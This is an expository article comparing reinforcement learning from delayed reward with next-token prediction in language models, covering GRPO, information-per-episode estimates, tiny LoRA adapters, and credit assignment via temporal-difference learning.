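# Reinforcement learning with delayed reward versus self-supervised prediction: why the former is harder and what this implies for AI capabilities

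## What are the two kinds of learning being compared?

Today's language models learn mostly in two ways. In self-supervised prediction, a model learns to predict one part of the data from another, so the correct answers come from the data and nobody has to write labels. For text, this is usually next-token prediction, in which the model predicts the next word or piece of a word (a token) at each point in a document. Developers use next-token prediction for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and they call the model before any reinforcement learning the base model. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a reward, a number that rates how well it did, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. The reward is often delayed, which means the model takes hundreds or thousands of actions before it receives a single pass or fail for all of them.

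Most researchers consider learning from delayed reward the harder of the two, but the usual explanations combine several separate difficulties. These difficulties are easier to distinguish when both methods are applied to the same problem.

A suitable one appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model to reason by reinforcement learning. For a number $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of

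$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x.$$

The answer is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. If $u$ is the inner root, then $x^2=a-u$ and $u^2=a+x$. Subtracting gives $u^2-x^2=x+u$, hence $u=x+1$. Substituting this into the first equation gives a quadratic in $x$, which yields the answer. Squaring both sides twice instead gives $x^4-2ax^2-x+a^2-a=0$, which has four real roots, but three are false roots introduced by the squaring. The four add up to 0, so a solver who forgets to check them will answer 0.

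### Predicting a written solution

Suppose the training data contain a textbook solution that takes the neat route. The model reads as far as "$u^2-x^2=x+$" and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 entries. The next token in the textbook is "$u$". The model's error, or loss, at this point is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to "$u$": about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the network to make "$u$" more probable here, at the expense of all the other tokens, and does the same at every other position in the solution. For the whole text the loss is

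$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}),$$

and training minimises its average over all the texts. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters (the numbers that training can change), $q$ for the problem, $o_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the written solution, $o_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $T$ for the solution's length. The expression $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after reading everything that precedes it.

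In reinforcement learning, the same $\pi_\theta$ is called a policy, which is a rule (here a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The network becomes a policy, without any changes, when it is used to generate text.

### Learning from the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model gets the problem without the textbook's solution and writes its own, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. One attempt, from start to final result, is called an episode or rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon.

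What counts as a step is partly a matter of choice. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes training an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, on conversations of about 15 model calls each. Packed into single sequences, these conversations average 16,500 tokens, not all of which the model generated. The horizon of such an episode is about 15 steps if each call counts as a step, and thousands if each token does.

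When the attempt ends, a program compares the final answer with the known one. DeepSeek's program looked for the answer in a specified place, such as a box. It gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for following the required format. It did not score the content of the reasoning. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 late in training.

The standard way to learn from such a score is a policy gradient, a method that makes the actions of better-scoring episodes more likely and those of worse-scoring ones less likely. Its rule is

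$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(q,o)-b(q)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right].$$

$J$ is the average reward that training maximises. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over problems and over the model's own attempts at them, so $o_t$ is now a token the model chose rather than one from a textbook. $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make that token more likely. $R$ is the episode's reward, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the expected score on this problem. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt beats the baseline, and less likely if it falls short.

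Lafuente-Mercado (2026) notes in *ARCA* that subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing the expected gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the chosen token. The expected gradient stays the same because the token probabilities always sum to one, so pushing equally on every token has no effect on average.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set the two rules next to each other, and the resemblance is striking. Training that minimises the prediction loss follows the direction

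$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}),$$

which is the very sum that appears inside the policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from DeepSeek, uses this fact to write supervised training and several kinds of reinforcement learning as a single formula with two things left open: where the text comes from, and what number multiplies the gradient. For imitation of a given solution the number is always 1. For the policy gradient it depends on the reward, and it can be negative.

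In an attempt that takes the wrong route, the model squares twice correctly and reaches the correct fourth-degree equation, but doesn't check the roots and answers 0. Its score is below the baseline, so the update makes every token of the attempt less likely, including the correct algebra. Lafuente-Mercado describes the standard practice as applying one number uniformly to all the tokens of the episode. Training can distinguish good steps from bad ones only over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in solutions that succeed.

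### Where the baseline comes from

One source for the baseline is a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. In the algebra example, it would estimate the chance that a half-finished solution will end in the right answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the usual policy-gradient method for language models, trains a value function alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* objects that the value function is typically a second network about as large as the policy, which requires extra memory and computing. It also objects that only the last token normally receives a score, which makes it hard to train an estimate that is accurate at every earlier token. Temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one, was meant to ease this second difficulty.

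The paper's alternative is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the weight, or advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores in the group vary. This advantage takes the place of $R-b$ for every token in the attempt. GRPO also limits how far a single update can exploit a change in the probabilities, and it often adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

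DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each problem. If we ignore the format reward and score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, then 4 correct attempts out of 16 give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct attempt counts for more when successes are rarer. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each.

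If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the whole group contributes nothing. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* gives the probability of such a group as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of attempts and $p$ is the pass rate, the chance that the current policy succeeds in one attempt. For 16 attempts, the probability is 44% at a pass rate of 5% and 85% at a pass rate of 1%. The agent's developers therefore allotted 16 attempts to tasks that the agent had failed in every recent trial and only 5 to tasks where it had always succeeded. With the extra attempts, 70 of the 112 tasks that the agent had failed in all four preliminary trials produced a mixture of successes and failures in the first pass through the data.

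GRPO does not need a value function, but it needs more attempts at each problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per problem than its predecessors because it calculates an attempt's advantage solely by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem.

### Three differences

Next to prediction, learning from the final answer differs in what the feedback contains, when it arrives, and whose text the model learns from.

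The reward rates an answer without correcting it. A textbook that continues with "$u$" gives the model the right token. A score of 0 for a wrong answer rules out that answer but doesn't show what the right one is or which line of the working to change. Morris and colleagues make the strong claim that without the reward, the model's own attempts contain no useful signal for improving at the task, even if they run to many thousands of tokens.

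The reward also arrives only after the model has made every choice in the episode, and the score could be due to any of them. Learning from it therefore requires credit assignment, which means working out which actions were responsible for the result.

Finally, in reinforcement learning the model's own behaviour determines what data it trains on, whereas a pretraining corpus is the same whatever the model does. If the model never tries introducing $u$, it gets no data on solutions that use it, and reward cannot make those solutions more likely. The model therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known in order to find better ones.

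Self-generated data can also help. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that trains a model on correct answers only. In one version, the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, and in the other, the model wrote fresh ones as it learned. The two did about equally well early in training, when the current model was still similar to the starting one, but later the fresh answers gave clearly better results on both benchmarks. As a model changes, it makes new mistakes it can learn from, which the old data do not contain.

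Reinforcement learning on long tasks has all three properties, which is why people tend to treat them as one, but they can occur separately. For example, if a model guesses a single missing word and is told only whether the guess was right, it gets a rating instead of a correction, but with no delay.

On-policy distillation separates them in another way. A student model writes its own text, and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on each token. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a version with seven specialist teachers and no reward for getting the task right. For each token the student wrote, the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given that token. This feedback is still a rating of the student's own text, but it is no longer delayed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version that supplies the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary,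 which show the student which tokens the teacher gives higher probability at that point, so the only feature of reinforcement learning left is that the student trains on text it generated.

DeepSeek reports choosing the more resource-intensive option because the one-number version leads to high variance in the gradient and often to unstable training. If so, learning from ratings has a drawback even when every token is rated, so delay cannot be the only reason it is harder.

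### Where the comparison comes from

The worry about late rewards is as old as the field. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered a program that has just won a game of chess. If a million decisions went into the win, does each deserve a millionth of the credit? Minsky thought that an equal split could work only where the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, and called the general difficulty the credit-assignment problem. (GRPO, as it happens, makes more or less that equal split.)

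The popular form of the contrast with prediction comes from Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook. In a 2016 talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. In his analogy, as reported in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning from human labels is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The ranking reflected how much the machine has to predict for each example. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that this ranges from a few bits for reinforcement learning to millions for video prediction, though he warned that the millions were "unreliable bits". In later slides, LeCun (2019) relabeled the cake "self-supervised learning".

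LeCun's cake analogy has a place for reinforcement learning, the cherry. The 2017 slides include the note "Not a jab at RL", though they also contain the claim that reinforcement learning without a model of its surroundings works in games but not in the real world. LeCun's remedy was a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. The agent can then test a plan in simulation before acting on it. The abstract of the 2016 NIPS talk *Predictive Learning* describes such models as a necessary component of reinforcement learning that plans ahead. On this view, an agent first learns to predict, then uses what it has learned to pursue reward.

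Language models are trained in much the same order, though not with LeCun's design. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two models that were first trained on next-token prediction, one on 32 trillion tokens and the other on 33 trillion. The developers then trained specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and other areas, using supervised training on good examples from each area, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Finally, they distilled more than ten of these specialists into a single student model.

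The supervised step is optional. DeepSeek skipped it for R1-Zero, the experimental model that produced the algebra above, and applied GRPO directly to the base model. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition, counting one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The initial 15.6% came from pretraining, before the model had received any reward.

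## How much information does a delayed reward carry?

A single pass or fail for thousands of tokens gives little feedback, and information theory measures how little in bits. Learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss provides 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10. The prediction loss is the same quantity calculated with the natural logarithm. If a model gave the textbook's "$u$" a probability of 0.01, its loss would be 4.6, which equals 6.6 bits, but at a probability of 0.9 the token would provide only 0.15 bits.

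### Bits per token and bits per episode

In his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used this measure to compare the two kinds of training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model that knows nothing can gain up to 16 bits from each token of pretraining text. Once it has learned how common each token is, the average falls to about 11. It falls further as the model learns to predict the next token from context, and Ord estimates that it is about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

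As a sanity check, Ord compares GPT-4's size with its training data. On Ord's rough figures, the model has $10^{12}$ parameters, which can hold $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and it trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, giving 3 bits of capacity per token. This check is loose because it counts every bit of a parameter's storage (about 30) as usable. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, cites research in which neural networks stored 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 has room for 0.2 bits per token. The paper also puts the typical loss on language-model data at around 1 bit per token. Ord's 3 bits may therefore be too high, but a factor of 3 hardly matters given how wide the gap with reinforcement learning is.

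Ord uses the length of episodes to estimate how much information reinforcement learning provides per token. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and a May 2025 release used about 23,000. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit, so spread over more than 10,000 tokens it provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Agents need longer episodes. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, allowed OpenAI's model o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an episode contains a million tokens of the model's own output, which would mean less than 1 bit per million tokens.

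Against 3 bits per token, these figures imply a gap of 30,000 times for the mathematics problems and 3 million times for the agent tasks. (Ord's own summary is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.)

The limit of 1 bit per episode applies to any policy gradient with a single pass-or-fail score, and Thinking Machines give a short proof. The update is the direction $S=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ for the whole attempt $o$, multiplied by the advantage $A$. The model wrote the attempt before anyone graded it. So $S$ contains nothing new about the grader's rule, which we can call $f$, and whatever the update reveals about $f$ has to come through $A$:

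$$I(S\cdot A;\,f\mid\text{history})\;\le\; I(A;\,f\mid S,\text{history})\;\le\; H(A).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits gained by learning a quantity's value. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$ bits regardless of the model's size, so an advantage with two possible values has at most 1 bit.

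The proof applies less well to agents. If an agent runs a project's tests halfway through a programming task, their output becomes part of the episode and contains information about what counts as success, so $S$ is no longer independent of $f$. Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients. An agent that also learned to predict its surroundings could get much more information from the same episode.

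### Why the pass rate matters

A pass or fail is worth a full bit only if both results are equally likely. Take a question with a one-token answer and let $p$ be the pass rate. If the learner sees the right answer, it gains $-\log_2 p$ bits. If it only finds out whether its own answer passed, it gains on average at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where the first term comes from the passes and the second from the fails.

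| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 |

The top row shows a model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens. Seeing the answer gives it about 92,000 times as much information as a pass or fail does on average. A pass gives the full 16.6 bits because it reveals the answer, but nearly every attempt fails, and each fail rules out only one of the 100,000 candidates.

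At a pass rate of 50%, seeing the right answer and being told pass or fail each provide 1 bit. Above 50%, the pass-or-fail column has the larger numbers because the two columns measure slightly different things. The middle column gives the surprise when the right answer is the one the learner gave probability $p$, whereas the right-hand column averages over both results. Pass or fail can't provide more information than the answer, since a learner that has seen the answer can mark its own attempt. The bottom rows show only that a learner that is nearly always right has little left to learn from either.

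Reinforcement learning from scratch starts at the top of the table and moves down as the pass rate rises. Going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to near certainty takes five tenfold steps, four of them below 10%. If each step took about the same amount of training, the learner would spend most of its time where a result carries almost no information. The updates would also be erratic, because all the learning has to come from the few groups of attempts that contain a success. With 16 attempts per question and a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one group in 6,250 does. Thinking Machines point out that if the policy never earns any reward, the entropy of the advantage is zero and training makes no progress.

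*Policy Information Capacity*, a paper on comparing reinforcement-learning benchmarks, uses a similar idea to measure difficulty. It proposes measuring the mutual information between the policy's parameters and an episode's score. If every parameter setting the learner might plausibly try scores 0, the learner can't tell from the score which setting is better.

Developers therefore try to keep the pass rate away from 0% and 100%. One method is a curriculum, in which the tasks get harder as the model improves. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out problems on which all the attempts got the same reward, because they are uninformative. Self-play keeps the pass rate near the middle automatically, because a program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games however strong it gets. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained this way. Pretraining needs these methods much less, because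 the text supplies the correct token at every position, however badly the model predicted it.

The reward also carries little information when the model almost always succeeds. At a 99% success rate, each attempt yields about 0.08 bits. This is a problem because many practical uses need a success rate above 99%, and Ord notes that reaching it may require training on tasks the model can already do.

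### Testing the count with very small adapters

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a very small change to the model should be enough to hold them. Thinking Machines tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192.

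The team trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), rewarding correct answers. For every condition, they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each update. Adapters of rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In a larger run with another base model, Qwen3-8B, and harder problems, the learning curves for different ranks were almost identical to each other and to that of full training. In supervised training on large collections of written answers, however, low-rank adapters kept up with full training for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

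The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. By comparison, the 32 trillion tokens used to train one of DeepSeek's V4 models would supply 4 terabytes at 1 bit per token. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

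By contrast, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found no average gain from a rank-1 adapter in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.5% both before training and after training with a rank-1 adapter, compared with 42.5% after training with rank 32 and 44.9% after full training. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs some minimum capacity.

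These differences are weak evidence. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise, and three of the six benchmarks contain only 30 problems each. More importantly, the comparison used the same learning rate for the adapters and for full training, whereas Thinking Machines found that the best rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full training. The rank-1 adapter may therefore have learned too slowly. Model size could also matter, since Morris and colleagues later found that very small updates work better on larger models.

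### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues pushed the idea much further. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model still has millions of parameters, so they devised a method, TinyLoRA, whose smallest version has a single one. It breaks each weight matrix down into its main components (the matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ of a singular value decomposition), keeps them fixed, and recombines them according to a short list of trainable numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$:

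$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $P_i$ are random and never change. If all the layers share one list, $u$ is the total number of trained parameters. With 13 parameters at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that could already follow instructions, on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. It compared reinforcement learning (GRPO, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data) with supervised training on written solutions. The team tried seven learning rates and averaged results over three random seeds. Updating 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with supervised training. Updating 120 parameters raised it to 95% and 84%, respectively. Supervised training worked best when it updated at least a million parameters.

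The result is remarkable, but the starting figure of 76% may understate what the untrained model can do. In their second experiment, on harder problems, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure they took from another paper. The developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6%. Prompts and answer formats differ between evaluations, so some of the rise from 76% to 91% may reflect a model learning to present its answers as the grader expects, which would not take many bits. The supervised models, at 83% and 84%, also ended up below the untrained model's scores in those other evaluations.

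The harder benchmarks are better evidence that training changed more than formatting. After reinforcement learning with 13 parameters, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 3.3% to 16.0%, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full training. The untrained and fully trained figures again come from the other paper, so differences in set-up may also explain part of this gain.

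Qwen may also be a special case. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that its pretraining data included similar problems, and Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. One explanation they offer is that the model already had the knowledge and training changed only the style, for example by making the answers longer. Thinking Machines had used Llama for their main experiments because the Qwen models' pretraining included data chosen to improve their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

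Even so, the experiment shows how far below the limit a model can be. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each make 90,000 episodes, which provide at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers in the final update take up 208 bits, about 0.2% of that maximum. Finding those numbers may have taken many more bits than storing them, but a shortage of bits evidently did not limit the learner on this task.

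### Are the reward's few bits better ones?

Supervised training does worse than reinforcement learning with the same 13 parameters, even though prediction supplies thousands of times more information. The usual explanation is that only a small part of what the model learns from a written solution concerns how to solve the problem, whereas all the information in a reward does. For example, a solution might use "hence" where it could have used "so", and the prediction loss penalises the model for guessing the wrong word, although the mathematics is the same.

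Morris and colleagues hypothesize that rewards help separate useful steps from incidental wording across many attempts at a problem. A word like "hence" appears about as often in correct solutions as in wrong ones, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel, whereas the updates to a useful step, such as checking the roots, add up. Supervised training has no rewards to compare and must treat every token as equally worth learning, so an adapter with 13 parameters has to use its capacity on wording as well as method.

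This is a good objection to treating bit counts as a measure of usefulness, and Ord accepts part of it. He agrees that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use to a model, whereas success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. How far the objection closes the gap depends on the text. At 3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens supply 30,000 bits. A single pass or fail supplies at most one bit, so it can contain more relevant information than the text only if fewer than one in 30,000 of the text's bits concern the task. This may well be true of random web pages and a particular programming task, but it is not true of a textbook solution to the same problem.

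The 13-parameter experiment is also inconclusive, because it changed both the type of feedback and the source of the training text. The reinforcement-learning models trained on text they had written themselves, while the supervised models imitated solutions from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if the supervised models trained on their own outputs. The supervised models might have needed more parameters because they were imitating someone else's style, rather than because they received feedback on every token.

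Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran an experiment that comes close to separating the two. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with a fairly large adapter of rank 64. Then they used on-policy distillation to train a student, the same model with a tiny adapter called TinyLoRA, on the teacher's token-by-token feedback. For comparison, they trained the same tiny adapter directly on the reward. On mathematics problems, the distilled students earned 10% more reward on average than those trained directly, after the same number of updates. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the distilled students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

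So a tiny adapter can learn from feedback on every token, at least when the feedback concerns the student's own text and comes from a teacher that is good at the task. This counts against the idea that a reward's bits are better because there are few of them. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, attributes the poorer results of direct training to the sparse reward. But the teacher's feedback was valuable only because the teacher had already learned from rewards, with a much bigger adapter. The relevance of the feedback therefore still matters, and an expert teacher is one way to make plentiful feedback relevant.

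Zhu and colleagues wanted small updates for a different reason, which is an advantage of learning from few bits. An update that takes up little space cannot have memorised many training problems, so a model that does well on those problems should do well on new ones too. Leaving out some smaller terms, they show that with high probability

$$\text{accuracy on new problems}\;\ge\;\text{accuracy on training problems}-\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}},$$

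where $C$ is the size of the compressed update in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems, as long as the new problems are of the same kind as the old. With 500,000 problems, an update of just under 2 kilobytes keeps the last term to about 0.1. A rank-1 LoRA adapter is hundreds of times too big for this. With their compressed students, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the untrained model in the four areas.

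### What the count leaves open

Ord calls these figures ceilings. A learner may get far less than 3 bits from a token, and far less than 1 bit from an episode, because the reward depends partly on luck. Suppose a model can use either of two methods on a problem and succeeds half the time with each. A pass or fail then has an entropy of 1 bit but doesn't help the model choose between the methods. If one method succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the model tries them equally often, each result carries about 0.03 bits of information on which is better, so the model would need about 34 attempts to gather one bit.

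Developers can increase the maximum information a reward carries by grading the result more finely. In the database experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a query earned 1 if it returned the right result, 0 if it returned a wrong one and −1 if the program could not read it. Three possible scores allow up to 1.6 bits. A programming task with ten tests could award a point for each test passed, giving eleven possible scores and up to 3.5 bits, though the actual amount would be lower because tests for the same program tend to pass and fail together. A score stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Finer scores also help GRPO because fewer groups of attempts end in an uninformative tie.

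The count also doesn't show how many bits a task requires. If the right habit is already among a thousand that a base model might apply, 10 bits are enough to pick it out. Learning English from passes and fails would take far more. R1-Zero's progress on at most two-thirds of a megabyte of feedback is unsurprising, because the feedback did not have to contain the mathematics. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning needs so little information because it learns narrow skills in depth, and that it will produce less breadth as a result.

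The count is most useful as a warning about tasks where the model starts with almost no chance of success. For those tasks, the pass rates in the table matter more than the length of the episode. If a model already succeeds some of the time, the example of the two methods is a better guide than the count, because a long episode contains many choices between methods.

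## How can a learner tell which actions earned a delayed reward?

Suppose an episode consists of $T$ yes-or-no choices, and only one of them affects the result. The reward is 1 if the learner answers yes at that choice and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which choice matters, and it starts by making all of them at random.

Give each choice its own parameter $\theta_t$, so that the probability of yes is $1/(1+e^{-\theta_t})$, and start every parameter at 0. Write $a_t=1$ for yes and $a_t=0$ for no. The derivative of the log-probability of the learner's answer is then $a_t-\tfrac12$. The average reward is one half, which serves as the baseline, so one episode changes the parameter for choice $t$ in proportion to

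$$g_t=\big(R-\tfrac12\big)\big(a_t-\tfrac12\big).$$

At the choice that determines the reward, $R$ equals $a_t$, so both brackets have the same sign and the push is always $+\tfrac14$. At every other choice, $a_t$ is independent of $R$, so the push is $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ with equal probability.

Averaging over $N$ episodes leaves the useful push at $\tfrac14$ while the random pushes shrink. The squares of the random pushes add up to about $(T-1)/16N$, and the square of the useful push is $1/16$, so noise and signal are equal after $T-1$ episodes. With 10,000 choices, that takes about 10,000 episodes, whereas a learner whose teacher names the right choice needs only one.

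Very little of this difficulty comes from a shortage of information. Identifying one choice in 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, which 14 pass-or-fail episodes could supply. A learner that knew exactly one choice mattered could keep a list of candidates and, after each episode, cross off those whose answers disagreed with the result. Each episode would remove about half of the wrong candidates, so after 20 episodes the right one would almost certainly be the only one left. The policy gradient needs hundreds of times more episodes because it keeps no such list and credits every choice equally.

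In the toy problem, the noise is harmless because it changes only parameters that don't affect the reward. In a neural network, all the tokens share the same parameters, so noise in the update for one token disturbs the others. Developers therefore have to average over many episodes or take small steps.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in two simulated control tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Their noise scale is the variance of a one-episode update divided by the squared length of the average update. In the toy problem, it is exactly $T-1$. They prove that the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the total reward has a fixed range and the true gradient does not shrink. When they lengthened episodes from 5 actions to 200, a factor of 40, GRPO's noise scale rose 41-fold for a swinging pendulum and 28-fold for a running robot.

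### One score for every token

Suppose the model starts the algebra problem by squaring both sides twice. It gets 0, checks the roots and finds that three are false. It then goes back, introduces $u$ and gives the right answer. GRPO makes every token of this attempt more likely, including the ones that led to 0.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, objected to this in October 2025 in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy described a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, of which a few succeed. Training then reinforces everything in the successful ones, wrong alleys included, on the strength of a single number. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" and contrasted it with a person, who would go back over a solution and work out which parts went well. (Karpathy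 also thought that the earlier method, imitating people, was much worse.)

The criticism is right about any single attempt, but over many attempts harmful steps still become less likely. The main drawback of uniform credit is therefore that learning takes many attempts, as in the toy problem. Averaging over attempts can't remove a harmless detour, however. If the model always recovers from squaring twice, it scores just as well with the detour as without it, so a reward for the final answer doesn't discourage the detour.

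The problem is worse for agents, which act over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins the attempt, uniform credit penalizes dozens of correct later actions just as much. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about web research, where a failed attempt may begin with the right searches and a successful one may include useless ones. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation, but a workable one for shorter episodes.

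### Learning from the next prediction

Richard Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) analysed a way to assign credit before the final result arrives. Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction with the next one, whereas conventional methods compare it with the actual outcome. If a chess program rates its chance of winning at 60% and one move later at 30%, something has probably gone wrong, and the program can lower its first estimate before the game ends. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used the idea, and Sutton proved that it converges in some special cases.

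The learner keeps a value function, with $V(s)$ as its estimate for situation $s$. After each step it calculates the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

which is the reward just received, plus the next estimate, minus the current one. It then moves the current estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which we can set to 1 for now. (Neuroscientists later used the same error to explain the firing of dopamine neurons.)

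For example, a learner might always pass through five situations, $s_1$ to $s_5$, in order and receive a reward of 1 after the last. All estimates start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the first episode, no estimate changes until the end, where the error is $1+0-0=1$ and $V(s_5)$ rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ brings no reward, but $V(s_5)$ is now 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and $V(s_4)$ rises to 0.25.

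| After episode | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | $V(s_3)$ | $V(s_4)$ | $V(s_5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
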